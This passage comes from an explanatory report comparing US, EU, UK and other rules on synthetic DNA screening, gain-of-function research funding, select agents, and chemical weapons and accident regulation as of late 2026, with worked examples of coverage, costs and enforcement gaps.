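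The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. The move certainly increases oversight intensity. A customer could learn little from a supplier's own assurance, since companies with good and poor software could publish the same statement.

The penalties fall heavily on the buyer. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the federal government. The act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, and a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part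 of the proceeds. A university that knowingly let its laboratories buy from unlisted suppliers while drawing grant money could therefore be sued by one of its own employees.

Under these penalties, a $300 order from the wrong company could in principle endanger the funding of a university that receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Universities will probably route purchases through a central office that blocks unlisted suppliers. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the policy to add a great deal of work for biosafety officers.

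Executive Order 14292 aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, but NSTM-6 does not do this. It says officials should carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", though the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that it has no mechanism to enforce this. Grant conditions bind only grant recipients, so the White House would have needed another legal authority or a new law to cover research without federal funding.

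The select agent rules and the smallpox statute apply regardless of who pays for the work. The select agent rules cover some viral genomes as well as the viruses themselves, so a private laboratory that held one of these genomes without permission would be breaking the law. These laws govern what people may possess, but they do not require suppliers to examine orders before shipping them. Federally funded and private laboratories therefore face the same prohibition on the most dangerous material but different checks before an order ships.

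The policy also leaves out the software that designs sequences. The Congressional Research Service notes that its compliance duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on developers of AI models or biological design tools. One reason to focus on supply is that a design does no harm until someone synthesizes it. Mehta and Hopkins describe synthesis as the key point for intercepting misuse.

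Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that screening was necessary but only one measure among many. She wanted more resources for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural epidemic. Her argument implies that, beyond some point, a dollar spent on vaccines would prevent more deaths than a dollar spent on stricter screening. This is plausible, but testing it would require estimates of how many deaths each dollar would prevent.

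### Benchtop machines

A laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer can make its own DNA instead of ordering it, so screening has to happen either at the sale, when the manufacturer can vet the customer, or in the machine, which can check each synthesis job.

A check at the sale is simpler and cheaper, but it happens only once, while a machine may run for years and serve many people in the same laboratory. It also covers only the buyer's identity, since nobody knows yet what the buyer will make. A check inside the machine covers every job and is closer to how mail-order genes are screened, but it requires more engineering and makes the laboratory rely on a screener to authorize its work. Some companies may have bought a synthesizer to keep their designs in-house, and they will want to know what the screener learns about each sequence.

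US rules have moved gradually from the first method to the second. The 2023 guidelines recommended that manufacturers use both, by verifying their customers and identifying sequences of concern before the machine makes them. The 2024 framework turned this advice into conditions for selling to federally funded customers. A compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) lists six: declare compliance publicly or to the customer and funding agency, screen the people who order machines, keep records of orders, screen for sequences of concern, report orders that may be illegitimate, and protect the equipment's information security.

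NSTM-6 goes further by requiring the machine itself to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. The machine may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified. Careful customer vetting alone no longer satisfies the rule. For federally funded buyers of new machines, the policy subjects genes made on benchtop synthesizers to nearly the same controls as genes ordered by mail, which neither checks at the sale nor the earlier guidelines had ensured.

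Gronvall noted that the policy covers only newly supplied equipment and that many synthesizers are already in use. The White House encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require either. Two federally funded laboratories could therefore own synthesizers with the same capability, and only the newer machine would have to block an unauthorized job.

Whether it is inconsistent to treat old and new synthesizers differently depends on the definition of consistency. An official who wants equal residual risk would object, because a machine's age does not affect the harm its products could do. An official who wants equal marginal cost might accept the difference, because building a refusal function into a new design may be cheap, while refitting or replacing a machine not designed for one could cost much more. The gap will shrink as old machines wear out,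 and a well-funded buy-back would shrink it faster.

Church's 2004 proposal to license instruments would have covered old machines from the start, because it would have applied to all owners regardless of when they bought their machines. A 2007 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Center for Strategic and International Studies also identified the owners of benchtop machines as a separate group that policy could address. NSTM-6 instead applies when a machine is bought, which suits a funding condition because universities already record what they buy with grant money. Licensing owners would require a register of machines, including those in private hands, and probably an act of Congress.

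### How much DNA goes unscreened

The best-known estimate is from 2017, when the IGSC, an industry group, put its members' share of global commercial gene synthesis at only about 80%. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* cites this figure as evidence of a gap. Some companies outside the group may screen orders, so the unscreened share may be smaller than the 20% that people often infer from the estimate. The figure is also a trade group's judgment of its own members' market share. It covers only gene synthesis, which is one part of the market for synthetic DNA, and it is nine years old.

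Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) describes companies instead of volumes. It reports that many US suppliers screen voluntarily, but that some in the United States and many abroad do not, because they want to keep costs down. Sentinel Bio's target for 2030 also counts companies, and is for more than 80% of providers of synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers.

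The two 80% figures measure different things: one is the share of orders screened, and the other is the share of companies that screen. In a market with 50 suppliers where the five largest fill 80% of orders, screening by only those five would cover 80% of orders but only 10% of companies. If only the 45 smaller companies screened, 90% of companies would screen but 80% of orders would go unchecked. The share of orders better shows how much material has been checked, while the share of companies better shows how common screening has become.

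The closest figure for the size of the gap that NSTM-6 leaves in the United States is an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. *A risk-based framework* cites it in describing what Executive Order 14292 was meant to cover. The share of DNA orders placed without federal funding could be very different. According to Mehta and Hopkins, most buyers of synthetic DNA are pharmaceutical companies, academic institutions and contract research or manufacturing firms, and two of those three groups are largely private. Federal grantees might therefore place much less than three quarters of US orders, although they may place a larger share of the orders that involve dangerous pathogens.

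Mehta and Hopkins also estimate that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global synthetic DNA orders. US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, depending on which products one counts, and any foreign supplier would have to meet US requirements to sell to them. The estimate assumes that the rules cover the whole US market and that foreign suppliers who adopt screening for American customers also apply it to some others.

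NSTM-6 meets the first assumption only in part. If US buyers placed 35% of the world's orders, and federal grantees placed two fifths of those (a made-up share), the policy would directly cover 14% of global orders. Coverage of the rest would depend on suppliers choosing to treat all their customers alike. Esvelt hopes they will. Many may, because running two procedures is awkward, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

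### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Two bills would extend the screening requirement to the private market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one of them, S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on January 29, 2026. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would require every provider that sells to US customers to screen, and would set up audits and adversarial tests to check that the screening works. It would also order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector.

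Members of the House introduced H.R. 10197 on August 31, also with bipartisan support, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Policy Soup's tracking page, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), gives the bill's purpose as improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". That wording shows how the bill differs legally from NSTM-6, in which the White House uses the government's power to set conditions on its own funding, while Congress can regulate trade whether or not the buyer has a grant.

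Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress. Its preferred version would cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, including those that sell to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. This answers the 2007 objection that legislation is too hard to update, because the statute would set the screening duty and leave the technical detail to an agency.

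The bills would also shift the main burden of compliance from buyers to suppliers. Under NSTM-6, a grantee that buys from an unlisted company can lose its funding, while the company loses only the customer. S. 3741 would put the duty on the company directly. This is probably more efficient, because there are far fewer suppliers than laboratories and suppliers already have the sequences. Several large US synthesis companies support legislation that would cover the whole market. The signers of a June 2026 open letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation helped to organize and presented in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), also supported such legislation.

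California passed a law in 2022 on gene synthesis purchases at its public universities, and the University of California issued purchasing guidance the following year. Legislators in New York and California have since introduced broader bills.

The most ambitious proposal abroad is the European Union's Biotech Act. The European Commission put it forward on December 16, 2025, and expects adoption in 2027. The act would require all businesses that sell or make nucleic acids in the EU to carry out screening, whoever their customers are. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of annual global revenue.

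The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, sets out sequence and customer checks for all users and providers operating in the country, but compliance is voluntary. It builds on existing law, including the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which regulates sites that hold certain pathogens and toxins. The British arrangement therefore resembles the American one for private buyers, in that the law regulates possession but the screening of orders is voluntary.

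New Zealand's government included in its Gene Technology Bill a screening mandate that would leave the details to regulators. The bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, a dispute that has little to do with screening.

| Rule or proposal | Who would have to comply | What enforces it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US policy NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, and suppliers who want to sell to them | Up to five years without funding; False Claims Act suits | Full force in October 2027 |
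| S. 3741 | All providers selling to US customers | Audits and adversarial testing | Bill in the Senate |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses selling or making nucleic acids in the EU | Audits; fines up to 5% of global revenue | Proposal; adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK guidance | Nobody; it advises all UK users and providers | None | Published October 2024 |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, including private ones | Left to regulators | Stalled |

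None of these is the strictest on every feature. The US policy has more developed testing than the UK guidance and harsh penalties for the people it covers, but the European proposal would cover private sales that the US policy does not. The European proposal is not yet binding.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* sorts countries into adopters, partial adopters and those with no explicit framework, and places the United States among the adopters. That label fits the government's intentions but does not reflect the gap in coverage. The common international reference is ISO 20688-2:2024, the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening orders, but countries are not required to follow it. China and India have no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech take part in the IGSC and attest that they screen.

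### Cost and NIST's funding

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security calls the cost of screening modest, and for a large supplier it probably is. Human review is the expensive part, and the industry argued over it in 2009, when a group of German firms drafted a code under which experts would examine matches by hand. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, instead proposed a purely automated check against a preselected list that they would continually update. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and critics considered it weaker than what many firms already did. Its backers withdrew the proposal within months.

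Falling prices make the problem worse because reviewing flagged orders takes up a larger share of revenue. Suppose a supplier fills 200,000 orders a year at $100 each, its software flags 1% of them, and each flagged order takes an hour of an expert's time at $75. The reviews cost $150,000, or 0.75% of the supplier's $20 million in revenue. If competition cuts the price to $20 an order, the same reviews cost 3.75% of revenue. A rival that does no reviews can charge less. The preamble to NSTM-6 says that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards, which explains why companies have asked Congress to regulate them.

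Large companies may also welcome rules because small competitors find them harder to bear. If software, testing and record-keeping cost a fixed $300,000 a year, a supplier with 200,000 orders pays $1.50 an order and one with 5,000 pays $60. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could therefore entrench the largest firms. They propose a competitive market in outside screening services, which would spare small suppliers from having to build their own systems. They also want tax incentives and export credits for these services, nearly all of which are American. These measures are partly industrial policy, and the case for them does not depend on how dangerous synthetic DNA is.

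NIST may lack the money for its duties under NSTM-6. It must write the standards, verify the screeners, maintain the list of sequences of concern, test suppliers and standardize the reporting procedures. Most of this is due within a year, and the policy makes it all "subject to the availability of funding". Endy said that NIST has a lot to do in very little time and that nobody knows whether the money will arrive.

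A delay at NIST would affect everyone else in the regime, because a company cannot become an Adherent Supplier without a verified screener, and grantees may buy only from Adherent Suppliers. If NIST had verified too few screeners by October 2027, the government would have to postpone the deadline, let grantees run short of DNA, or accept hastily tested screeners. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a mandate without validated ways to measure screening may become a paperwork exercise, and that requiring outside screening too early could constrict the market.

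The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029, text on Congress.wiki) would authorize a relatively small sum, $5 million a year from 2026 to 2030, for NIST to develop screening standards and tools. The $25 million total would come out of money already authorized for NIST's laboratories, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. The bill predates NSTM-6, so its sponsors did not set the amount with NIST's new testing duties in mind.

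## Rules on dual-use and gain-of-function research

DNA screening limits what a laboratory can buy, and a federal statute that binds everyone in the country limits which pathogens it may hold. The rules on which experiments it may do are mostly conditions on federal research money, and the White House rewrote them in July 2026.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. They keep a list of pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register, submit to inspections and limit access to people who have passed a security risk assessment.

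In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities, of which 22% were commercial or private. Inspectors made 196 visits, although some entities may have had several. The program had 8,902 people with active security assessments and refused access to 18. Laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. One laboratory recovered its lost material, the other eight losses turned out to be record-keeping errors, and none of the releases made anyone ill. These figures suggest that registered laboratories are fairly safe, but they don't cover anyone who holds an agent without registering.

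The Federal Select Agent Program can suspend or revoke a registration, though it did neither in 2024. According to CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations*, violators can also face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an entity. Suspected crimes, such as unauthorized possession, go to the FBI.

Congress wrote a consistency norm into this law. Under Title 42 of the United States Code, the safeguards for a listed agent must be "commensurate with the risk" it poses, including the risk of theft or terrorism. But this norm requires consistency only among listed agents, so whether an agent is listed matters far more than its rank on the list. The program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* reports that officials removed five agents on January 16, 2025. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that had been among the agents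 most often registered with the CDC. A laboratory that held only those species could leave the program that day without changing what it held.

The list also consists of organisms, whereas much of the concern about dual-use research is about what scientists do to them. The program reviews certain restricted experiments on listed agents, but an experiment that made an unlisted virus more dangerous could fall outside it. The government has relied on funding conditions to cover that kind of work.

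### Funding rules before 2026

The first of these conditions, from 2012 and 2014, applied to "dual use research of concern" involving certain kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins. In the fall of 2014 the government also paused funding for gain-of-function studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or harmful. A 2017 framework then required HHS to review such projects before funding them.

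Few projects reached that review. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had referred four since 2018. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and HHS declined to fund the fourth. Over roughly the same years, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the dual-use list. The low number of referrals could mean that dangerous enhancement is rare or that officials read the criteria narrowly. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS adopt standard terms for identifying such projects, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

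In May 2024 the Biden administration replaced the 2012, 2014 and 2017 documents with a single policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, gave it an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024) for *The New York Times*. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

NIH planned to apply the policy from May 6, 2025, but rescinded that plan after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5. The order, which also covered DNA screening, required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and the White House science office to write a replacement policy. In June, NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern and countries without adequate oversight, and suspended all the others, according to a University of Maine notice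 to its researchers. The White House missed its September 2025 deadline (Reason, 2025) and released the new policy ten months later. In the meantime, researchers had no settled procedure for getting suspensions lifted.

### The July 2026 policy

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20. It bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

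1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity to it, or the protection a vaccine gives;
3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

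The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or the loss of trade in a major crop. Under a footnote, officials are to weigh those consequences against a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments, so they have some discretion in applying the ban.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biology societies, describes the policy as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. Oversight now depends on predicting what an experiment could lead to. This covers research on unlisted viruses, but it is harder to apply than a list, because two competent scientists can agree on whether a pathogen is listed and still disagree about the prediction.

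The policy has a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, for work that could produce one of the outcomes. Agencies may fund this work after an outside review. The government defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts, and excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This threshold is a poor guide to expected deaths. A hypothetical experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing something that killed ten million people would have 1,000 expected deaths, yet experts might well call that result highly unlikely.

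Before applying for federal money, researchers must determine whether their project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to the answer in writing. If it may be either, they carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis with their university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated official at the university certifies that the application is truthful.

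The funding agency then checks every proposal it is considering for risky work that the applicant did not identify. For potentially dangerous projects, it requests a full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiment itself, not just improve locks and training, so that the work cannot become dangerous gain-of-function research.

The case next goes to a new independent review body serving the whole government, with members from fields including microbiology, law enforcement and ethics. It should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 in an emergency or where national security requires it. It must name its members and report publicly each year, which would partly address GAO's complaint that HHS tells the public too little about its reviews. The agency still makes the final funding decision.

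Most applicants will attest that their work is neither dangerous nor potentially dangerous, and the review body may audit up to 25% of these negative attestations a year. If it audited the full 25%, chosen at random, a researcher who filed one false attestation would have a one in four chance of an audit. One who filed four would have about a 68% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75⁴). But the policy sets no minimum, so the review body could audit none and still comply.

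After a grant is awarded, the university committee checks each reviewed project against its mitigation plan at least once a year. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop at once and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. If the researcher fails to recognize and report such a result, both researcher and institution can lose their current federal funding and be barred from more for up to five years. The False Claims Act also applies, as it does to DNA purchases. Because the penalties cover failure to recognize a dangerous result, researchers who are unsure have a strong reason to stop and report.

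### What the policy leaves out

How the policy treats an experiment depends on who pays for it and where it takes place.

| Experiment that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research | Treatment under the July 2026 policy |
| --- | --- |
| Paid for by a federal grant | Banned |
| Paid for privately, at a university with federal life-sciences funding | The university must identify it and report it to its main funding agency once a year; the government encourages the university to stop it |
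| Paid for privately, at a company with no federal funding | The government encourages equivalent oversight; neglecting it may count against later applications for funding or contracts |

The requirement in the second row goes further than the rule on DNA purchases, because a university that receives federal grants must also look into research that the government does not fund. But an annual report is a weaker duty than a ban, and the government acknowledges in the policy that stopping such work everywhere would take a new statute. An interagency group is to explore options for privately funded research.

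The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board by law. GAO says the board proposed in such bills would approve federal funding for high-risk research. A statutory board would be harder for a later president to abolish, but it would leave the same gap.

Britain has binding rules that apply regardless of who funds the research. Its 2001 security act serves much the same purpose as the Select Agent Program, and the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 cover experiments. Anyone who genetically modifies microorganisms in a British laboratory must assess the risk and notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before first using a site for such work. Work in the two highest of four risk classes needs official consent before it begins. These regulations mainly address accidents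 and do not ban any category of research outright. British law is therefore stricter than the American policy on private companies that modify dangerous viruses, but it could permit a publicly funded experiment that would be ineligible for funding under the American policy.

The American policy also exempts purely computational research, unless it involves an "entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person on a government list. Scientists may develop models and software and use them to design new forms of biological agents, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make those agents. The White House will convene a group to monitor the combination of biology and AI, a milder response than the one it chose for laboratory work.

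The case for exempting designs is the same as in DNA screening, and a rule on software would also cover much harmless research. But the exemption fits poorly with the rest of the policy, in which the government counts an "information hazard" among the negative consequences that can make research dangerous and tells researchers to consider informational risks. A laboratory could therefore lose funding partly because its results would be dangerous to publish, while a computational group that produced similar information would face no such ban.

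### Implementation

The review body was due on October 18, 90 days after July 20. Guidance for universities was due on November 17, although the policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days for what appears to be the same task. Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up their committees and train their researchers.

NIH said in its July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the guidance and review body existed. They were still paused in early September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. There has been little public sign since then that agencies have met the autumn deadlines.

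While agencies are late with the research policy, a project that the review body might approve in 90 days cannot proceed, and some suspended projects have now been waiting for almost a year and a half. The White House's delay on DNA screening had the opposite effect, because federal grantees faced no new binding standard for buying DNA in the meantime.

NIH is also rewriting its general laboratory safety rules. The current guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft from August 2026 would extend them to toxins, prions and natural agents that cause human disease (NIH 2026). This would remove an old inconsistency, in which a laboratory could need a safety committee's approval to modify a fairly mild microbe but not, under these guidelines, to grow a more dangerous natural one. Comments on the draft closed on October 19. Compliance would remain a condition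 of NIH funding.

### Reception

In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, presents the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Researchers, universities and agencies would each have to vouch for a project, and the office says independent review would help restore public trust. It also says that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research, and that it allows the development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures.

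Several scientists doubt that the standard is clear. The Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes Lipsitch, now at Stanford, as saying that the possible ways of implementing the policy range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The range is so wide because much depends on how people read a few words. For example, a laboratory that studies how an ordinary hospital bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic may well produce the third of the seven outcomes. One reviewer could see no serious threat to society because such resistance is already common, while another could refuse the project because resistant infections kill many people. Under a lenient reading, a researcher can also attest that a bad result is very unlikely, and perhaps nobody will audit the claim.

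Gronvall, who called DNA screening necessary, is more critical of this policy. She thinks its purpose is to "put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious diseases. The policy's text offers little evidence that the government intends this, but the policy could have that effect anyway. A university that could lose all its federal life-sciences money over one misjudged project has good reason to discourage borderline work, including work the review body would have approved.

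The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the policy would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This is close to the economists' marginal-cost argument, since it implies that better laboratories could provide the same safety with less loss of knowledge. Neither Segal nor the government has offered figures for the comparison. A defender of the ban could reply that no laboratory is perfectly safe, and that a single escape of a virus designed to spread could kill more people than decades of research would save.

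Experts disagree about what benefits would be lost by banning gain-of-function research of concern. Of the eight whom GAO interviewed, seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four said it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. The other four disagreed, and one of them argued that developers respond to threats found in nature, not to ones made in a laboratory. Seven agreed that the research can pose safety and security risks. Seven could not name an outbreak that had definitely come from it, while one believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

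## Chemical controls

Governments have regulated dangerous chemicals for much longer than made-to-order DNA, and most of the rules are treaties or statutes that apply regardless of who funds the work. Separate laws deal with weapons, accidents, attacks on chemical sites, purchases by bomb-makers, and harm from long-term exposure.

An American factory that keeps five tonnes of chlorine in a tank must plan for an accidental leak, because it holds more than 2,500 pounds (about 1.1 tonnes). Until July 2023, federal officials could also require the factory to protect the tank from attackers. Anyone who used the chlorine as a weapon would break a treaty and a federal statute. The European Union's accident rules would not cover the same tank, because they start at ten tonnes.

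| Harm | Main rule | Trigger | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose, plus yearly quantities for declarations | In force |
| Accidents, US | Risk Management Program | Quantity of a listed substance in one process | In force; proposal to cut it back |
| Accidents, EU | Seveso III | Quantity on the whole site | In force |
| Theft and attack, US | Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards | Quantity and concentration of listed chemicals | Lapsed in July 2023 |
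| Homemade explosives, EU | Regulation 2019/1148 | Type of buyer and concentration | In force |
| Toxicity, US | Toxic Substances Control Act | A new chemical, or a federal review of an old one | In force; fee power extended in September 2026 |
| Toxicity, EU | REACH | One tonne a year per company | In force; revision overdue |

### Weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Because this definition depends on purpose, it also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, so a state cannot escape the ban by developing a new poison. The US list of select agents does not cover new agents in this way.

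Inspectors cannot directly observe what a chemical is intended for, so the treaty also sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with a history as weapons and almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have modest commercial uses. Countries must declare sites that make, process or consume more than a set amount of these in a year, which ranges from one kilogram to one tonne depending on the chemical. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make many plastics. Countries must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year. They must also declare large plants that make other organic chemicals, whose equipment could in principle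 be used to make weapons.

The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, checks these declarations on site. In a typical recent year it planned 241 industry inspections, 169 of them at plants that make no scheduled chemicals. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, so inspectors visit about one in twenty each year, many with five days' notice. These short visits work best for checking whether a declared plant matches its declaration, and are much less likely to find an undeclared plant.

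Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because governments fear that an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass them or invite retaliation.

The regime has nonetheless led to the destruction of every stockpile its members declared, the last of which the United States finished destroying in July 2023. Members have also updated the treaty. In 2019 they agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, after someone tried to murder a former Russian spy with one in England in 2018. But membership does not guarantee compliance. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force dropped sarin and chlorine after the country joined in 2013.

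National laws apply the ban to individuals. In the United States, someone who makes, holds or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for any term of years, or face the death penalty if someone dies. Prosecutors once used this statute against a woman who had tried to injure her husband's lover with toxic chemicals. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014 because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover ordinary local crimes. A rule based on purpose can cover much more than its drafters intended. The July 2026 policy on dangerous research, which depends on possible consequences, has a similar problem.

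### Accidents

In the United States, the main rule on accidents that could harm a plant's neighbors is the Risk Management Program, which EPA runs under the Clean Air Act. It applies to facilities that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance in a single process. The list has 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances, according to GAO's *Chemical Accident Prevention* (2022). A separate "general duty" in the same law requires the owner of any site with extremely hazardous substances, whatever the quantity, to operate it safely, but not to file a plan.

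A covered facility must analyze its worst possible release, review its past accidents, coordinate with local emergency services, and send EPA a plan that it renews every five years. Its other duties depend on the danger to the public. Program 1, the lightest, is for processes whose worst release would not reach the public and that have had no accident with off-site effects in five years. Program 3, the heaviest, covers most of the chemical industry and requires a detailed hazard analysis. Program 2 covers the rest, often simpler processes at smaller businesses. Of the 11,444 facilities active in December 2020, GAO counted 6,914 with at least one Program 3 process and 648 with only Program 1 processes.

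The EU's Seveso III directive takes its name from an Italian town near a chemical plant that released dioxin in 1976. It covers about 12,000 sites, close to the American number, and divides them into two tiers. Operators in the lower tier must notify the authorities and adopt a written policy for preventing major accidents. Those in the upper tier must also submit a safety report and an emergency plan for the site, while public authorities write a plan for the area around it and consider the danger when they approve new buildings nearby.

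The American threshold for chlorine is about a ninth of the European one, and the threshold for ammonia about an eleventh, so the American rule covers much smaller quantities of both. But EPA considers each substance in each process separately, whereas Seveso III adds up substances with similar hazards across the site. It divides each quantity by that substance's threshold and applies if the fractions sum to at least one. A European site with 6 tonnes of chlorine (threshold 10) and 25 tonnes of ammonia (threshold 50) is below both limits, but the law covers it because 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1.

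Inspection differs far more between countries. Under Seveso III, officials should visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless they have a program of visits based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards, which lets some countries visit less often. If half of the 12,000 sites were upper-tier, the default intervals would mean 8,000 visits a year.

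EPA inspected 284 facilities in 2019, about 2% of the total, with 43 credentialed inspectors. At that rate it would need 40 years to inspect them all once. The interval is shorter in places because nine states and four counties run some or all of the program themselves. EPA had inspected 625 facilities in 2012, and the number of its inspectors fell to 35 in 2020, the lowest in a decade, according to the trade publication HSToday. Even before this decline, a review by the agency's inspector general, EPA (2009), found that EPA had never inspected or audited 296 of the 493 facilities it had identified as high-risk. At 151 of those 296, a worst-case accident could affect at least 100,000 people.

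Activity may have recovered since. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* reports 472 compliance monitoring activities and 237 enforcement cases on chemical accident risk in fiscal year 2025, but these totals include work under other laws, so they are not directly comparable with the 284 inspections.

### Four versions of one rule

The Risk Management Program has changed direction with each recent president. EPA expanded it in January 2017, removed most of the new accident-prevention duties in 2019, expanded it again in March 2024, and proposed in February 2026 to undo much of the 2024 version. Facilities do not have to comply with most of the 2024 duties until May 2027, so EPA could withdraw them before then. The agency took comments until May 11, 2026. In August the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*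 (2026) that it expected a final rule before the end of the year.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) estimates that its proposed changes would save about $235 million to $240 million a year. Roughly 70% of the savings would come from cutting back a requirement that some refineries and chemical plants adopt safer technology where practicable. The proposal would also cut back independent audits and some of the information available to the public. When EPA issued the 2024 rule, it estimated that accidents at these facilities caused more than $540 million in damage a year. The requirements would have to prevent a little under half of that damage to pay for themselves, which seems unlikely because they mostly add to an existing program. But the damage estimate is an average over a few ordinary years, so it leaves out the rare disasters that safer technology is supposed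 to prevent.

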